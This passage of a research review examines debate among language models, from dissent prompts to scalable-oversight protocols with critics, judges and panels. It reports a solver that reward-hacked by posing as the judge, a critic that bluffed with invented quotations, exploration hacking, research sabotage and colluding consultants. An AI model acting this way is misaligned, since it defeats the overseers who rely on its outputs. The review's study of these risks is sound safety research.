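Without such training, a debate can make confidence even less informative. Bertalanič and Fortuna found that Qwen's average confidence on hard academic questions was 4.2 points higher for right answers than for wrong ones when it revised alone, but only 1.4 points higher in a debate. An alternative is to judge agents by their record instead of their stated confidence. In *Remember and Reweight* (2026), each agent looks up similar past debates and marks a peer's answer as reliable if that peer was usually right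 in them. This requires a store of debates with known outcomes.

### Different personas, same answers

Developers often try to create variety by giving each agent a persona, such as a cautious analyst or a contrarian. Ferreira and colleagues found that their debaters were less accurate when they had personas, and also tested whether the personas made them disagree. They used each model's internal representations to convert 50 persona descriptions into vectors, then formed teams of three whose personas ranged in 11 steps from nearly identical to as different as possible. The amount of disagreement in the first answers was the same at every step.

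The loss of accuracy tended to be smaller for more capable models. Llama 4 Scout, the largest, scored 87% on MMLU in debates with very different personas and 83% in a vote without personas. This result comes from one model on 100 questions, but it leaves open whether personas might help the strongest models.

Raising the temperature can also change the wording of responses more than the answers. When Zhu and colleagues raised it from 1.0 to 1.2, Qwen sometimes gave the same answer in Chinese or Korean, and the number of different answers fell slightly.

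Directly asking for variety has a more mixed effect. *Argument Collapse* (2026) compared what models and people wrote about public controversies. Asking models for several diverse answers lowered the share supporting the proposition from 56.1% to 49.6%, almost exactly the human figure. But a typical model still covered only about half of the main arguments people made. A group can therefore be balanced between two positions and still overlook many of the reasons for holding them.

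### Asking for dissent at the right moment

*When Outputs Disperse, Does Epistemic Revision Follow?* (Arman, 2026) tested temporary dissent directly. Five copies of a model discussed a false premise, such as that eating only lemons cures cancer, as if it were settled. At turn four, a message gave them the correct information. The discussion ended when the group accepted the correction, or after ten turns. Unlike most debates between models, this one brings in new evidence, so the group resembles a scientific community that has agreed too early and then sees a contrary result.

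A program measured how similar the five replies were at each turn. A separate model converted each reply into a vector so that replies with similar content lay close together, and the program calculated

coherence = 1 / (average squared distance of the vectors from their mean + a small constant).

If coherence rose far above its level in the previous three turns, for instance, the program prompted every agent to name a distinct flaw, blind spot or counterfactual in the consensus on the next turn. The discussion then continued as usual. Other groups received the same prompt at random turns, and one set of groups had five permanent personas instead. Each condition covered 31 premises, with ten runs per premise. A group counted as recovered if, in any turn from the correction onwards, its replies contained at least two expected keywords and a gpt-4o-mini judge ruled that it had accepted the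 correction.

| Condition | Recovery, gpt-4o-mini | Recovery, gemini-2.5-flash |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary discussion | 43.9% | 27.1% |
| Permanent personas | 35.8% | Not tested |
| Dissent at random turns, about 0.9 requests per discussion | 52.9% | Not tested |
| Dissent at random turns, 1.0 to 1.2 requests per discussion | 57.4% | 27.1% |
| Dissent when replies became too similar | 61.6% | 26.1% |

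For gpt-4o-mini, dissent triggered by similarity raised recovery by 17.7 points, and permanent personas lowered it by 8.1 points. Arman sees this as what transient diversity predicts, that temporary disagreement helps and lasting disagreement harms. The claim that temporary disagreement helps is better supported. Ferreira and colleagues found that even nearly identical personas make small models less accurate, so the permanent personas may have lowered recovery for reasons unrelated to how long the disagreement lasted. The timing of the dissent may not matter much either, since dissent triggered by similarity beat dissent at random turns by 4.2 points, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

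Gemini's replies also became less similar after a request for dissent, but its groups recovered no more often. To find out why, Arman measured changes of position separately from changes of wording. The gpt-4o-mini judge rated the group's position at each turn from −3 (strongly for the false premise) to +3 (strongly against it). It was instructed to give −3 even if five agents defended the premise with five different explanations. After a request for dissent, the rating rose by an average of 4.1 points for gpt-4o-mini's groups and 1.3 for Gemini's, which soon moved back.

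The judge also sorted 160 individual replies that followed such requests. In 94% of Gemini's replies, the agent changed the argument but kept the false premise, compared with 24% for gpt-4o-mini. Gemini's agents conceded the point in 2% of replies and gpt-4o-mini's in 49%. In the lemon discussion, Gemini's agents disagreed about whether lemons worked through alkalinity, acidity or some process in the cells, but all of them concluded that lemons cure cancer. A measure based only on text would have counted this as successful dissent.

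The experiment covers only two small models and one type of task. The consensus was false in every discussion, so a request to find flaws in it pushed the agents towards the truth. The same request might lead a group to abandon a correct answer. On a few easy premises that gpt-4o-mini usually rejected, recovery was slightly lower with dissent. Recovery could also be brief. When Arman had 31 discussions per condition regraded, the number with at least one accepting turn rose from 16 to 21 with triggered dissent, but the number with two in a row rose only from 12 to 13.

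Using a model as the grader adds some uncertainty, but it probably doesn't explain the difference between the two models. A second judge, from the Gemini family, graded Gemini's discussions even more strictly. One person who rated 52 turns agreed with the main judge on 81% of them, and on 66% of the turns where the two model judges disagreed.

### Measuring disagreement and deciding when to stop

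Useful disagreement has to be about the answer, so a designer should measure differences in answers before differences in wording. In *The Value of Variance*, Tang, Meng and colleagues (2026) use the share of pairs of agents that disagree. If three of five agents answer 25 and two answer 40, six of the ten pairs disagree, and the score is 0.6. This score shows whether a method preserves different answers, but not whether the method helps. To test that, the designer should use questions with known answers and compare how many wrong answers the group corrects with how many right ones it abandons. The results should again be compared with those of a group of agents that reconsider alone for the same number of rounds.

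Disagreement that persists to the end is a warning sign that the answer may be wrong. On GSM8K, Tang and colleagues used a score from 0 to 1 that combined the variety of the answers, the disagreement left at the end and the effect of removing one agent. The score averaged 0.67 when the group was wrong and 0.09 when it was right. Hard questions probably cause both the disagreement and the errors, so forcing the agents to agree would hide the warning without necessarily improving the answer.

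Models can agree on a wrong answer, so agreement is not a reliable reason to stop a debate either. In *From Debate to Decision* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2026), Claude Haiku 4.5, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-32B debated 4,158 questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU with ten options per question. The models initially disagreed on 1,963 of them. After three rounds, all three agreed on a wrong answer in 23.9% of these cases. The share was 12% in mathematics and 35% in law.

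Wang and colleagues therefore separate the end of the debate from the decision to act. They average the probabilities that the three models give to each option. They then use questions with known answers to find a cutoff that the right option passes about 95% of the time. On a new question, the system keeps every option that passes, acts if only one is left, and sends the question to a person if there are several. This method flagged 82% of the unanimous wrong answers, but also 32% of the unanimous right ones. A simpler rule, which acts only if the leading option has an average probability of at least 95%, flagged 79% and 27%. Unlike the simpler rule, the more complex method gives the reviewer a list of the options that are still plausible.

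More rounds cannot replace such a check. In *Completing Missing Annotation* (2026), models debated whether documents were relevant to a search. Models that agreed in the first round still agreed in the second in 96% of cases. Continuing past the second round pushed the cases still in dispute towards a wrong verdict of "irrelevant". *HCP-MAD* ends a debate between two agents when both keep repeating their answers or swap them back and forth, and then puts the question to a larger vote.

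These rules suit debates in which no new evidence arrives. If the agents can run tests, a designer can instead require the group to test every serious option a minimum number of times before settling on one. This resembles the standard of evidence that Rosenstock and colleagues suggest for science.

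## How much should debaters and critics share when a judge oversees them?

In an oversight debate, the models never have to agree, because a judge decides between them. The rules can therefore keep a disagreement going for as long as it helps the judge. The designer chooses which answers the debaters defend, what each debater reads before it speaks, and how much the judge sees. The reasons for these choices go back to Irving and colleagues' 2018 case for debate.

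### Reading one branch of the argument

A complete examination of a claim would follow every argument for it, every objection to each argument, and every reply to each objection. With ten possible replies at each of six moves, there would be a million lines of argument, but a debate follows only one. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) explains Irving and colleagues' comparison to a game of Go, which follows a single path through the possible moves but is still evidence of who plays better. Each debater picks the line that will most damage its opponent's case. If that line fails, the judge can infer that weaker ones would have failed too.

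The formal version of the argument comes from complexity theory. A polynomial-time judge's working time grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. According to *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024), Irving and colleagues argued that such a judge can correctly answer any question in PSPACE if the debaters play optimally. PSPACE contains the problems a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes, and almost certainly includes many that the judge could not solve alone.

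Cross-examination extends the result to a larger complexity class, NEXP. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes it as letting a debater erase its opponent's memory of the debate so far and ask the opponent to commit to whether a statement is true. The reply then goes back into the main debate. The opponent can't shape its reply to fit an argument it has forgotten, so limiting what it sees helps reveal contradictions to the judge.

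Optimal debaters have unlimited computing power, which real ones lack. A dishonest debater could give an obfuscated argument, a long one with a flaw that neither side can find in a reasonable time. Under the classic rules, such an argument wins or forces a draw, because the honest debater has to point to the flaw. In a newer protocol, prover-estimator debate, one side breaks its claim into subclaims and the other only assigns each of them a probability. Its guarantee holds for stable problems, where small changes in these probabilities don't change the final answer. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* gives a simpler protocol for the same class of problems, with a stronger guarantee based on dominant strategies, which are best whatever the opponent does. These proofs concern games with strict rules, but most experiments let the models argue freely. *Investigating the limits of free-form debate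 as a scalable oversight strategy* (Tan, Tsyplenkov and colleagues, 2026) examines that looser form.

### What else has to be true

Buhl and colleagues set out what a developer would have to show before relying on debate. Their example is an AI system that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage that research, for instance by producing false results. The developer trains the system through debate and then has to defend four claims: that the system has learned to play the debate game nearly as well as possible, that playing well means being wrong in only a small share of cases, that this share won't grow much during use, and that the remaining errors can't add up to a disaster.

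The first claim fails if a model avoids good strategies during training so that training never reinforces them. Researchers call this exploration hacking. A debater might hold back a strong counterargument that it doesn't want people to know about. Both debaters in the sketch are copies of the system under training, so both might hold back the same counterargument without exchanging messages. Cutting the links between them wouldn't prevent this.

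The second claim requires that the protocol be free of obfuscated arguments, that the questions be stable, and that human judgements be mostly sound. Judges' random mistakes should average out over many debates, but a bias they share will not. Buhl and colleagues also suspect that some truths are hard to defend by explicit argument, such as a researcher's sense of which project will work.

To support the third claim, the developer keeps training the system while it is in use, and to support the fourth, it limits what the system can do between updates. The developer also runs several debates on each finished research paper and accepts the paper only if it passes all of them. If a bad paper has a one in ten chance of passing each debate, its chance of passing three is one in a thousand if the debates fail independently, but still one in ten if they all fail for the same reason. Buhl and colleagues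 don't think anyone can yet make a strong safety argument of this kind, mainly because nobody knows how to rule out exploration hacking.

### Where the disagreement ends

In Zollman's communities, researchers keep disagreeing only while they have seen different evidence. Debaters with assigned sides disagree because the rules require it. Neither can concede too early, however persuasive the other is, and only the judge can settle on an answer. Assigning sides therefore removes one route to premature convergence but leaves three others.

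The debaters may both defend wrong answers. Assigning them fixed sides keeps two answers under consideration but does not introduce a third. *FindTheFlaws* (2025) points out that training could reward a debater for choosing the answer that is easiest to defend over the most accurate one, which may make two wrong answers more likely. A critic who only has to find fault with one proposed answer avoids part of this problem, because the judge can reject that answer without having a better one.

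The debaters and the judge may also share an error, so no one raises the objection or the judge doesn't recognise it. If the debaters can choose their sides, they may agree too soon. The simple form of debate in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025) assumes that both debaters will act as adversaries. Fixed sides nominally ensure this, but they make one model defend an answer it may not believe.

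### One critic who has seen the answer

Many early experiments hid a text from the judge and let the debaters quote from it, so a debate could help by passing on evidence. *On Scalable Oversight with Weak LLMs Judging Strong LLMs* extended the tests to mathematics, coding and logic. When the judge could see everything the debaters saw, debate did not significantly beat asking the weak judge directly, according to *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*.

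Elasky and colleagues also let the judge see everything when they compared consultancy with their own format, in which the critic may agree with the proposer. They tested both on programming problems and visual logic puzzles, using one model, stronger than the judge, as both proposer and critic.

They scored the judge by macro-F1. For each of the two verdicts, "correct" and "incorrect", precision is the share of such verdicts that are right, and recall is the share of the answers deserving that verdict that receive it. Then

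F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall),

and macro-F1 is the average of the two F1 scores. Suppose a proposer is right 60.8% of the time and the judge endorses everything. The judge's accuracy is 60.8%, which looks respectable. Its F1 is 0.756 for "correct" and 0 for "incorrect", so its macro-F1 is only 0.378.

Debate raised macro-F1 by 7 to 16 points over consultancy in three of five debater-judge pairings and made no difference in the other two. Most of the gain came from judges endorsing fewer wrong answers. This is the error that matters most if the verdict serves as a reward, because a model rewarded for wrong answers will learn to give more of them.

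A later post, *When does debate help a weak judge* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), added three pairings on mathematics, bringing the total to eight. Debate beat consultancy in five of them. The scores below are macro-F1 multiplied by 100.

| Task | Debater / judge | Judge sees the answer only | Answer and its defence (consultancy) | Answer and one critique | Full debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
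| Logic | Gemini 3.1 Pro / 3 Flash | 71.9 | 76.6 | 89.6 | 90.6 |
| Logic | Opus 4.6 / 4.5 | 62.1 | 61.5 | 76.1 | 77.3 |
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B / 35B | 66.1 | 69.2 | 84.6 | 83.3 |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B / 20B | 78.9 | 77.7 | 77.3 | 79.1 |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | 72.9 | 74.1 | 75.2 | 73.9 |
| Mathematics | Qwen3.5-122B / 35B | 64.1 | 53.5 | 70.9 | 69.0 |
| Mathematics | gpt-oss-120B / 20B | 75.0 | 68.2 | 72.7 | 74.6 |
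| Mathematics | Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | 62.5 | 54.1 | 62.5 | 57.5 |

On mathematics, comparing debate with consultancy makes debate look better than it is, because the proposer's defence of its own answer made every judge worse than seeing the answer alone. The gpt-oss judge is one of the five successes, yet it did no better with a full debate than with no argument. Compared with showing the judge only the answer, adding a critique clearly helped in four of the eight pairings.

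Rebuttals added almost nothing to the benefit of a single critique, and they required more computation. In the three original successes, judges gave the same verdict with and without rebuttals in 94% to 99% of cases, and the weakest judge scored five points lower on mathematics with them.

Elasky and colleagues name two conditions for success. The critic must be better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge must check the criticism instead of just summarising it. In the two original failures, the critic had almost no advantage, and the judges checked less once a critic had spoken. For gpt-oss, the share of correct verdicts in which the judge worked through the problem itself fell from 67–82% without a critic to 16–31% with one.

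The evidence for the second condition is weaker than for the first. These rates come only from verdicts that turned out right, so they don't show how carefully a judge checks a critic that is wrong. In the later post, the judge's recall in the larger Qwen pairing fell from 0.875 when the critic was right to 0.466 when the critic was wrong. Questions that fool the critic are harder, which explains some of the drop, but the authors suspect that much of what the judges do is rubber-stamping. If so, the judge mostly repeats the critic's opinion and will make the same errors.

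A reader of that post objected that macro-F1 can favour a judge whose verdicts are more evenly divided, even when those verdicts are no better than guesses. This is a fair point about the measure, but it doesn't overturn the result, because plain accuracy also rose in all five successful pairings, by 2.5 to 10.9 points.

How much the critic should share with the proposer is still open. In the experiments by Elasky and colleagues, the critic always saw the proposed answer before taking a position, and both debaters could read the reasoning behind that position for the rest of the debate. Nobody compared this with a critic who first worked on the problem alone. There is some reason to try it, since most errors on the logic puzzles came from adopting the proposer's framing. A critic who had never seen the answer couldn't adopt its framing, but also couldn't point to a faulty line in it. Elasky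 and colleagues also didn't train any models on the verdicts, so their results don't show how debaters would behave once they had learned what wins.

### Letting the debaters agree

Jiang and colleagues tested the opposite arrangement, in which the models try to settle their disagreement before the judge rules. They compared this with debate, using 620 expert-level questions on which one consultant was right and the other wrong. The consultants spent up to five turns looking for the crux, meaning the premise or step that divided them, and then each decided whether to switch answers. In a third condition, the judges read advice from two consultants who never saw each other's arguments.

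| Consultants | Judge alone | Better consultant alone | Separate advice | Debate | Disagreement resolution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 | 19.2% | 64.4% | 59.3% | 52.2% | 56.5% |
| GLM-4.6 and Kimi K2 Thinking | 19.9% | 64.9% | 54.6% | 46.3% | 67.6% |
| Average | 19.6% | 64.6% | 57.0% | 49.2% | 62.1% |

The debates did not help these judges choose between the two answers, since guessing, which is right half the time, would have done as well. Separate advice did better than debate for both pairs, and better than resolution for GPT-4o and Claude. Reading each other's arguments helped the consultants only when they could act on what they read, and only in one of the two pairs.

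The 62.1% is also a poor measure of the judges. The consultants reached a common answer in at least 96% of cases, and GPT-4o-mini, one of the two judges, accepted that answer 605 times out of 607, so any oversight came from the consultants themselves. When they agreed on a wrong answer, as they did in roughly a third of the discussions, there was almost nothing to prevent its acceptance. They also tended to report high confidence in the wrong answers they adopted or kept, so a judge could not have identified the bad agreements by asking how sure they were.

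Whether debate worked better than resolution, in which the experts settle their disagreement first, depended on the judge's ability. With GPT-4o and Claude as consultants, resolution beat debate by 6.3 points for the weakest judges but trailed it by 2.8 and 3.7 points for stronger ones, which can learn from the disagreement. These results fit an earlier suggestion by Irving and Askell, mentioned in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, that debate helps only above a minimum level of judging ability.

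The results of Elasky and colleagues do too, if the relevant ability is checking arguments rather than solving problems. Gemini 3 Flash solved only 12.5% of the logic puzzles by itself but could check a critic's objection against the grids. A small model reading two rival arguments about graduate-level chemistry has nothing comparable to check them against. Human judges may do better, as *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) found.

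Resolution depends on the consultants following instructions and reasoning in good faith, which oversight can't take for granted. Jiang and colleagues assume that they do, and say that both procedures are vulnerable if they don't. Two dishonest consultants could mislead a judge who accepts 605 out of 607 agreements just by agreeing with each other.

### What training does to a critic

In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model using a model judge's verdicts as the reward, a method called reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF). This method is vulnerable to reward hacking, in which the model being trained learns to exploit the judge's mistakes. A Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model wrote solutions to competition mathematics problems, and the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite judged them without access to the answers. In the debate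 condition, the model that wrote the solutions also played the critic. If the judge accepted a solution in six of eight sampled verdicts, the solver received a reward of 0.75 and the critic 0.25.

Without a critic, the solver learned to insert comments in which it posed as the judge. It did so in about 90% of solutions by the time training was 30% complete, and in nearly all of them later. Its reward kept rising as its accuracy fell. With a critic, the judge's verdicts stayed informative for much longer and accuracy held near its peak. Accuracy peaked at 74.7% with a critic, 72.6% without one, and 77.3% when a program rewarded the true answers, so debate closed 45% of the gap (2.1 of 4.7 points). The stability matters more than the two-point gain because, on questions without known answers, a developer can't see when accuracy starts to fall and so doesn't know when to stop training.

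The critic also hacked the judge. In early trials without a word limit, it wrote longer and longer critiques and won almost every time because the judge favoured length. Limits of 50 to 150 words restored the balance. Kenton and colleagues think that debate training produces a hacked judge by default unless the designer restrains the players, but they admit that a short critique may leave no room to explain a subtle error.

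Training also taught the critic not to concede, because it earned more reward whenever the solver earned less. It often conceded early on, and one version of its instructions told it to confirm correct solutions, but by the end it almost never conceded, whatever its instructions were. In preliminary runs, debates that allowed draws did no better than training without a critic, and neither did debates with a critic that stayed fixed while the solver learned. Elasky and colleagues have proposed a different reward scheme for a critic that may agree. Agreement earns nothing, but both sides are penalized if they agree on a wrong answer. This would discourage early agreement, but it requires someone to find out that the answer was wrong, which nobody can do on the questions that most need oversight.

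Rebuttals were more useful in the work of Kenton and colleagues than in that of Elasky and colleagues. Kenton and colleagues weakened the judge by switching off its private reasoning and holding its replies to under fifty words. The critic learned to bluff this judge by inventing quotations from the solution and writing its accusations in capitals, and the judge often believed it. When the solver could answer the critique, the judge's verdicts got worse more slowly, and accuracy came close to that of the normal judge with a single critique. A rebuttal made no difference with the normal judge. A reply therefore seems to help when the critic has learned to mislead and the judge can't catch it alone. A test without training will rarely produce these conditions.

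There is still little evidence on training. Kenton and colleagues report that in a similar experiment by Wells and colleagues, on easier problems, the solver became more accurate but the critic increasingly fooled the judge with spurious objections. Both experiments used mathematics, where a claim is right or wrong. A judge of research plans would have less to check claims against.

### Judges who miss what the critic misses

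A critic helps only with errors that it sees and the judge doesn't. Suppose each of them misses 20% of errors. If their misses are independent, an error gets past both in 4% of cases. If the misses have correlation r, the figure is

0.2 × 0.2 + r × 0.2 × 0.8,

which comes to 12% for r = 0.5. The critic is as good as before, but three times as many errors get through.

The correlation isn't zero in practice. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measure the similarity of two models by how often they agree beyond what their accuracy would produce:

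similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

Observed agreement is the probability that two models would choose the same option if each drew its answer from its own probabilities. Chance agreement is how often they would agree if they were independent and spread their errors evenly over the wrong options. For two models that are each right 70% of the time on questions with four options, it is 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 / 3 = 0.52. If they actually agree 76% of the time, their similarity is (0.76 − 0.52) / (1 − 0.52) = 0.5. Unlike a count of agreements, this measure doesn't rate two accurate models as similar merely because both are usually right.

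Goel and colleagues then had nine models judge other models' free-text answers to difficult questions without an answer key. Judges were more lenient toward models similar to themselves. Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of the smaller Qwen2.5-7B's answers as correct but only 67% of Llama-3.1-70B's, although Llama was more accurate on the multiple-choice version (51% against 41%). The pattern was not limited to models from the same family. After controlling for accuracy, the researchers found partial correlations between similarity and judges' scores of 0.35 to 0.65 across all nine judges.

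Goel and colleagues found that, among 130 models, the more capable ones made more similar errors, even when they came from different developers. Kim and colleagues found the same tendency in their study of ensembles. These results are correlations from multiple-choice tests of models that are now old, and Goel and colleagues didn't test debates. The trend is still unwelcome, because people will rely on model judges most when the models are too capable for people to check.

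Elasky and colleagues paired debaters only with judges from the same model family. A commenter on their post noted that related models may understand each other's arguments better but may also miss the same errors. Elasky and colleagues thought the second effect more likely and planned to test pairs from different families. Until someone runs that test, a critic from another developer looks like the safer choice, provided it is still better than the judge at finding errors.

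### When a participant wants to mislead

The network models discussed so far assume honest participants. Zollman's scientists may be unlucky or stubborn, but they report what they find. Oversight debate exists because the participants may not be honest, and when sides are assigned, one debater has to argue for something false whenever the other is right. This is the main reason not to apply conclusions about sparse networks directly to debate.

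Some models do include misleading agents. *How to Beat Science and Influence People* (Weatherall, O'Connor and Bruner, 2018) adds two kinds of participant to the model Zollman used. Policy makers update their beliefs on some of the scientists' results but run no trials, and a propagandist wants them to prefer the worse option. The model is based on the tactics of the tobacco industry, which publicised real studies that happened to favour it. In one version, the propagandist fabricates nothing but reads every scientist's results and passes on only those that favour the worse option. In many of the simulations, the scientists converged on the truth while the policy makers became nearly certain of the opposite.

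Policy makers who heard from more scientists were harder to deceive, and the updating rule shows why. Each batch of trials shifts the logarithm of the odds in proportion to its successes minus its failures. Suppose that K scientists each run n trials a round of the better option, which succeeds with probability 0.5 + ε, and that the policy maker hears directly from m of them. The average pull towards the truth is then proportional to

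m × 2nε − K × s,

where s is the average excess of failures over successes, counting batches that point the right way as zero. With ten trials each and a success rate of 60%, 2nε is 2 and s is about 0.47, so the policy maker is safe on average if she hears from more than 24% of the scientists. At a success rate of 55%, the values are 1 and 0.79, and she needs to hear from 79%. The harder the question, the more misleading results there are to pick from.

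A judge is in much the same position as the policy maker. A debater can mislead with nothing but true statements, so checking that every quotation in a speech is genuine won't protect the judge. An opponent can protect the judge by supplying what the first debater left out, but needs access to the same material and enough room to present it. Weatherall and colleagues also found that journalists who try to be fair to both sides can unwittingly have the same effect as a propagandist. Similarly, a debate that gives each side one speech of equal length may make a lopsided question look balanced.

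Misleading agents can also change which network is best for the researchers themselves. According to Weatherall and colleagues, Holman and Bruner (2015) modelled an industry that shares biased data with scientists, and found that the scientists then do best when they are highly connected to one another. This reverses Zollman's advice, which applies when evidence misleads only by chance. The reason is plausibly the same as for the policy maker. If one neighbour is biased, a scientist with two neighbours gets half of her outside evidence from the biased one, while a scientist with twenty gets a twentieth.

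When several critics report to one judge, their links to the judge should therefore be considered separately from their links to each other. Links to the judge resemble the policy maker's links to scientists, and more of them should help as long as the critics don't all miss the same errors. Links among the critics are riskier because they can spread a false accusation, although they also expose it to critics who could refute it. In Holman and Bruner's model, the honest scientists have fresh data to counter the biased results. Critics who only read and write have no such data, and in Hao and colleagues' experiment, GPT-4o rarely kept to the right answer when most of its peers were wrong.

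Delaying contact between critics can reduce this conflict. Each critic would first examine the answer alone and send its report to the judge, who keeps it unchanged. The critics and the proposer would then read all the reports and reply to specific claims, preferably ones they can test by running code or checking a quotation. The first stage prevents one critic's mistake from influencing the other reports, and the second gives the others a chance to expose a critic that is lying. No experiment has compared this sequence with keeping critics fully separate. The second stage requires extra model calls, and the results on rebuttals suggest that these would be worthwhile mainly with critics who have been trained to win.

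## Should several judges confer before they decide?

A model that trains against one judge can learn that judge's weaknesses, as the solver did in Kenton and colleagues' experiments. Several judges may be harder to exploit if they have different weaknesses. A designer who appoints a panel also has to choose its connectivity, that is, whether the judges vote separately or discuss the case first.

### Why a panel might be harder to fool

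Voudouris, Witte and Akata make the theoretical case for juries in *Judge hacking in recursive debate protocols* (2026). According to *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), they show that a dishonest debater can win if the judge makes systematic errors, and argue that a diverse jury could reduce this risk. Adding jurors doesn't help if they all share a bias, because a majority vote preserves it. Voudouris and colleagues also consider it crucial that a jury be reliable on any claim a debater can steer the debate towards, not just on average.

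A post from the UK AI Security Institute, *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, explains why a judge's average accuracy can mislead. The debaters' behaviour determines which questions reach the judge, so trained debaters may concentrate on unusual questions that the judge gets wrong. Suppose a judge is wrong on 1% of ordinary questions. A debater that can steer every debate to that 1% will always win. If three judges are each independently wrong on 1% of questions, a majority of them is wrong on only about 0.03%. The debater can still win by finding one of those questions, but there are far fewer to find. The panel gives no protection if all three judges are wrong on the same 1%.

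Carro and colleagues found that some models favour the argument they read first. Llama-3.1-8B chose the true statement 83.3% of the time when the argument for it came first, but only 42.4% when that argument came second. The figures for Gemma-3-4B were 67.7% and 27.3%. Qwen2.5-7B also favoured the first argument, so a panel of these three small models would share the weakness even though they come from three developers. Claude Sonnet 4 showed no such preference, so it could help a panel resist a debater that benefits from speaking first.

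Early results with panels were encouraging. The review *Artificial Authority* describes a 2024 study by Verga and colleagues in which a panel of smaller, varied models voted on the quality of answers. On trivia questions, the panel's agreement with people, corrected for chance, was 0.906, compared with 0.841 for GPT-4 alone. However, the panel judged ordinary answers, not arguments meant to win a debate.

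### Voting and conferring on the same debates

Carro and colleagues tested panels on debates about ten scientific and technological developments, such as nuclear fusion and supersonic flight. They collected judgments from 507 people and more than 75,000 from models. In each debate, one copy of Claude Opus 4.5 defended a true statement and another defended a false one. Each copy had three turns of at most 100 words.

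About half the judges began with a false general belief that made the false statement more plausible. For example, someone who believes supersonic aircraft never existed is more likely to accept that the United States only researched commercial supersonic flight in the 1970s than that it banned such flights. The researchers asked the human judges what they believed and balanced the numbers with and without the false belief. Models mostly did not have the false belief, so the researchers instructed half of them to hold it.

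Every judge gave an answer and a confidence rating from 0 to 100 before the debate and again after it. In some conditions the judges then conferred. Human judges chatted online in groups of two to four for three to ten minutes. Model judges exchanged messages for two rounds and gave a verdict in the third. The varied panels drew on five models from three developers, while the identical panels used only Claude Sonnet 4.

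| Judges | How they decided | Right before the debate | Right after the debate | Right after conferring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | Alone | 41.3% | 57.6% | |
| People | Vote of three | 43.1% | 62.5% | |
| People | Vote of three, weighted by confidence | 45.8% | 65.3% | |
| People | Free discussion | 52.0% | 63.0% | 62.2% |
| One Claude | Alone | 52.3% | 50.8% | |
| Three Claudes | Vote | 50.5% | 53.8% | |
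| Three Claudes | Vote weighted by confidence | 52.5% | 55.3% | |
| Three Claudes | Free discussion | 51.1% | 50.5% | 50.0% |
| Three Claudes | Forced consensus | 50.8% | 49.0% | 44.0% |
| Seven Claudes | Free discussion | 50.5% | 50.9% | 48.1% |
| Three varied models | Free discussion | 59.9% | 59.5% | 63.1% |
| Seven varied models | Free discussion | 61.3% | 58.3% | 64.3% |

The rows for votes and forced consensus count group decisions, and the others count individual judges.

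Debate helped people who judged alone. About 21% of them switched from the false statement to the true one, and 4% switched the other way. In consultancy, accuracy fell from 51.3% to 48.8%, although the judges became much more confident.

The weighted vote's 65.3% is the best human result, but it got only two more groups right out of 72 than the plain vote. With so few groups, the margin of error is about 11 points, so the lead over single judges is uncertain too. Carro and colleagues formed the groups afterwards from people who had read the same debate in three of the conditions, so the groups never met as panels. In those conditions, 58.6% of people were right after the debate. A majority of three independent judges with that accuracy would be right 62.8% of the time, which almost exactly matches the plain vote. People's errors may therefore have been independent enough for voting to work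 as the theory predicts.

Discussion did not improve accuracy. Of the 127 people who discussed a debate, seven gave up the right answer and six gave up the wrong one. Average confidence still rose from 65.8 to 71.1. Longer discussions might have helped, and the groups were too small to rule out a modest gain or loss.

Forced consensus was the only procedure that clearly reduced the accuracy of identical models, but part of that drop may come from the scoring. Carro and colleagues counted panels that never agreed as wrong, and there were about 16 of these. Twenty-four panels began with a right majority but were scored as wrong, and five began without one but were scored as right, for a net loss of 19. If all 16 deadlocked panels had begun with a right majority, deadlock would account for 16 of that loss and agreement on the wrong answer for only three. A designer could send deadlocks to a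 person, which would make forced consensus less harmful than the table suggests.

### Who gives way?

When three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 conferred, their average accuracy hardly changed, but many individual answers did. After the debate but before conferring, judges with the true general belief were right 97.1% of the time, and those with the false one were right 3.9% of the time. After conferring, they were right 84.7% and 15.3% of the time, respectively. The first group's losses and the second group's gains nearly cancel out, as they would under the neutral copying that Choi and colleagues describe.

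Judges changed their answers mainly because they were outnumbered. In these panels, 25.1% of minority judges changed their answer, compared with 8.2% of majority judges. When the panel had to agree, the figures were 53.8% and 5.1%. How often minority judges changed their answer also depended on which side was right.

| Panel | Minority judges who gave up the right answer | Minority judges who gave up the wrong answer |
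|---|---|---|
| Three identical models | 25.8% | 17.7% |
| Seven identical models | 16.5% | 8.6% |
| Three varied models | 18.7% | 25.8% |
| Seven varied models | 11.1% | 27.8% |

In identical panels, minority judges who were right gave way more often than those who were wrong, even though they had been more confident before conferring. In varied panels, the minority judges who were wrong gave way more often. This difference between identical and varied panels is statistically clear for seven judges but not for three.

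Carro and colleagues suggest that wrong positions may have been more persuasive among identical judges, but their instructions may also have produced this pattern. They told each judge to answer from an assigned point of view and to revise it if the debate gave strong enough reasons. A judge that kept a false belief may have given more weight to the first instruction. A model whose false belief was not assigned might be easier or harder to correct.

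The design also made the minority right about half the time. With the rates for seven identical judges, conferring lowers average accuracy unless minority judges are wrong about twice as often as they are right. Minorities among competent judges are probably wrong that often, so conferring might raise their average accuracy. It would not improve the panel's verdict, because a minority that joins the majority doesn't change the outcome of a vote.

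### What made the varied panels better?

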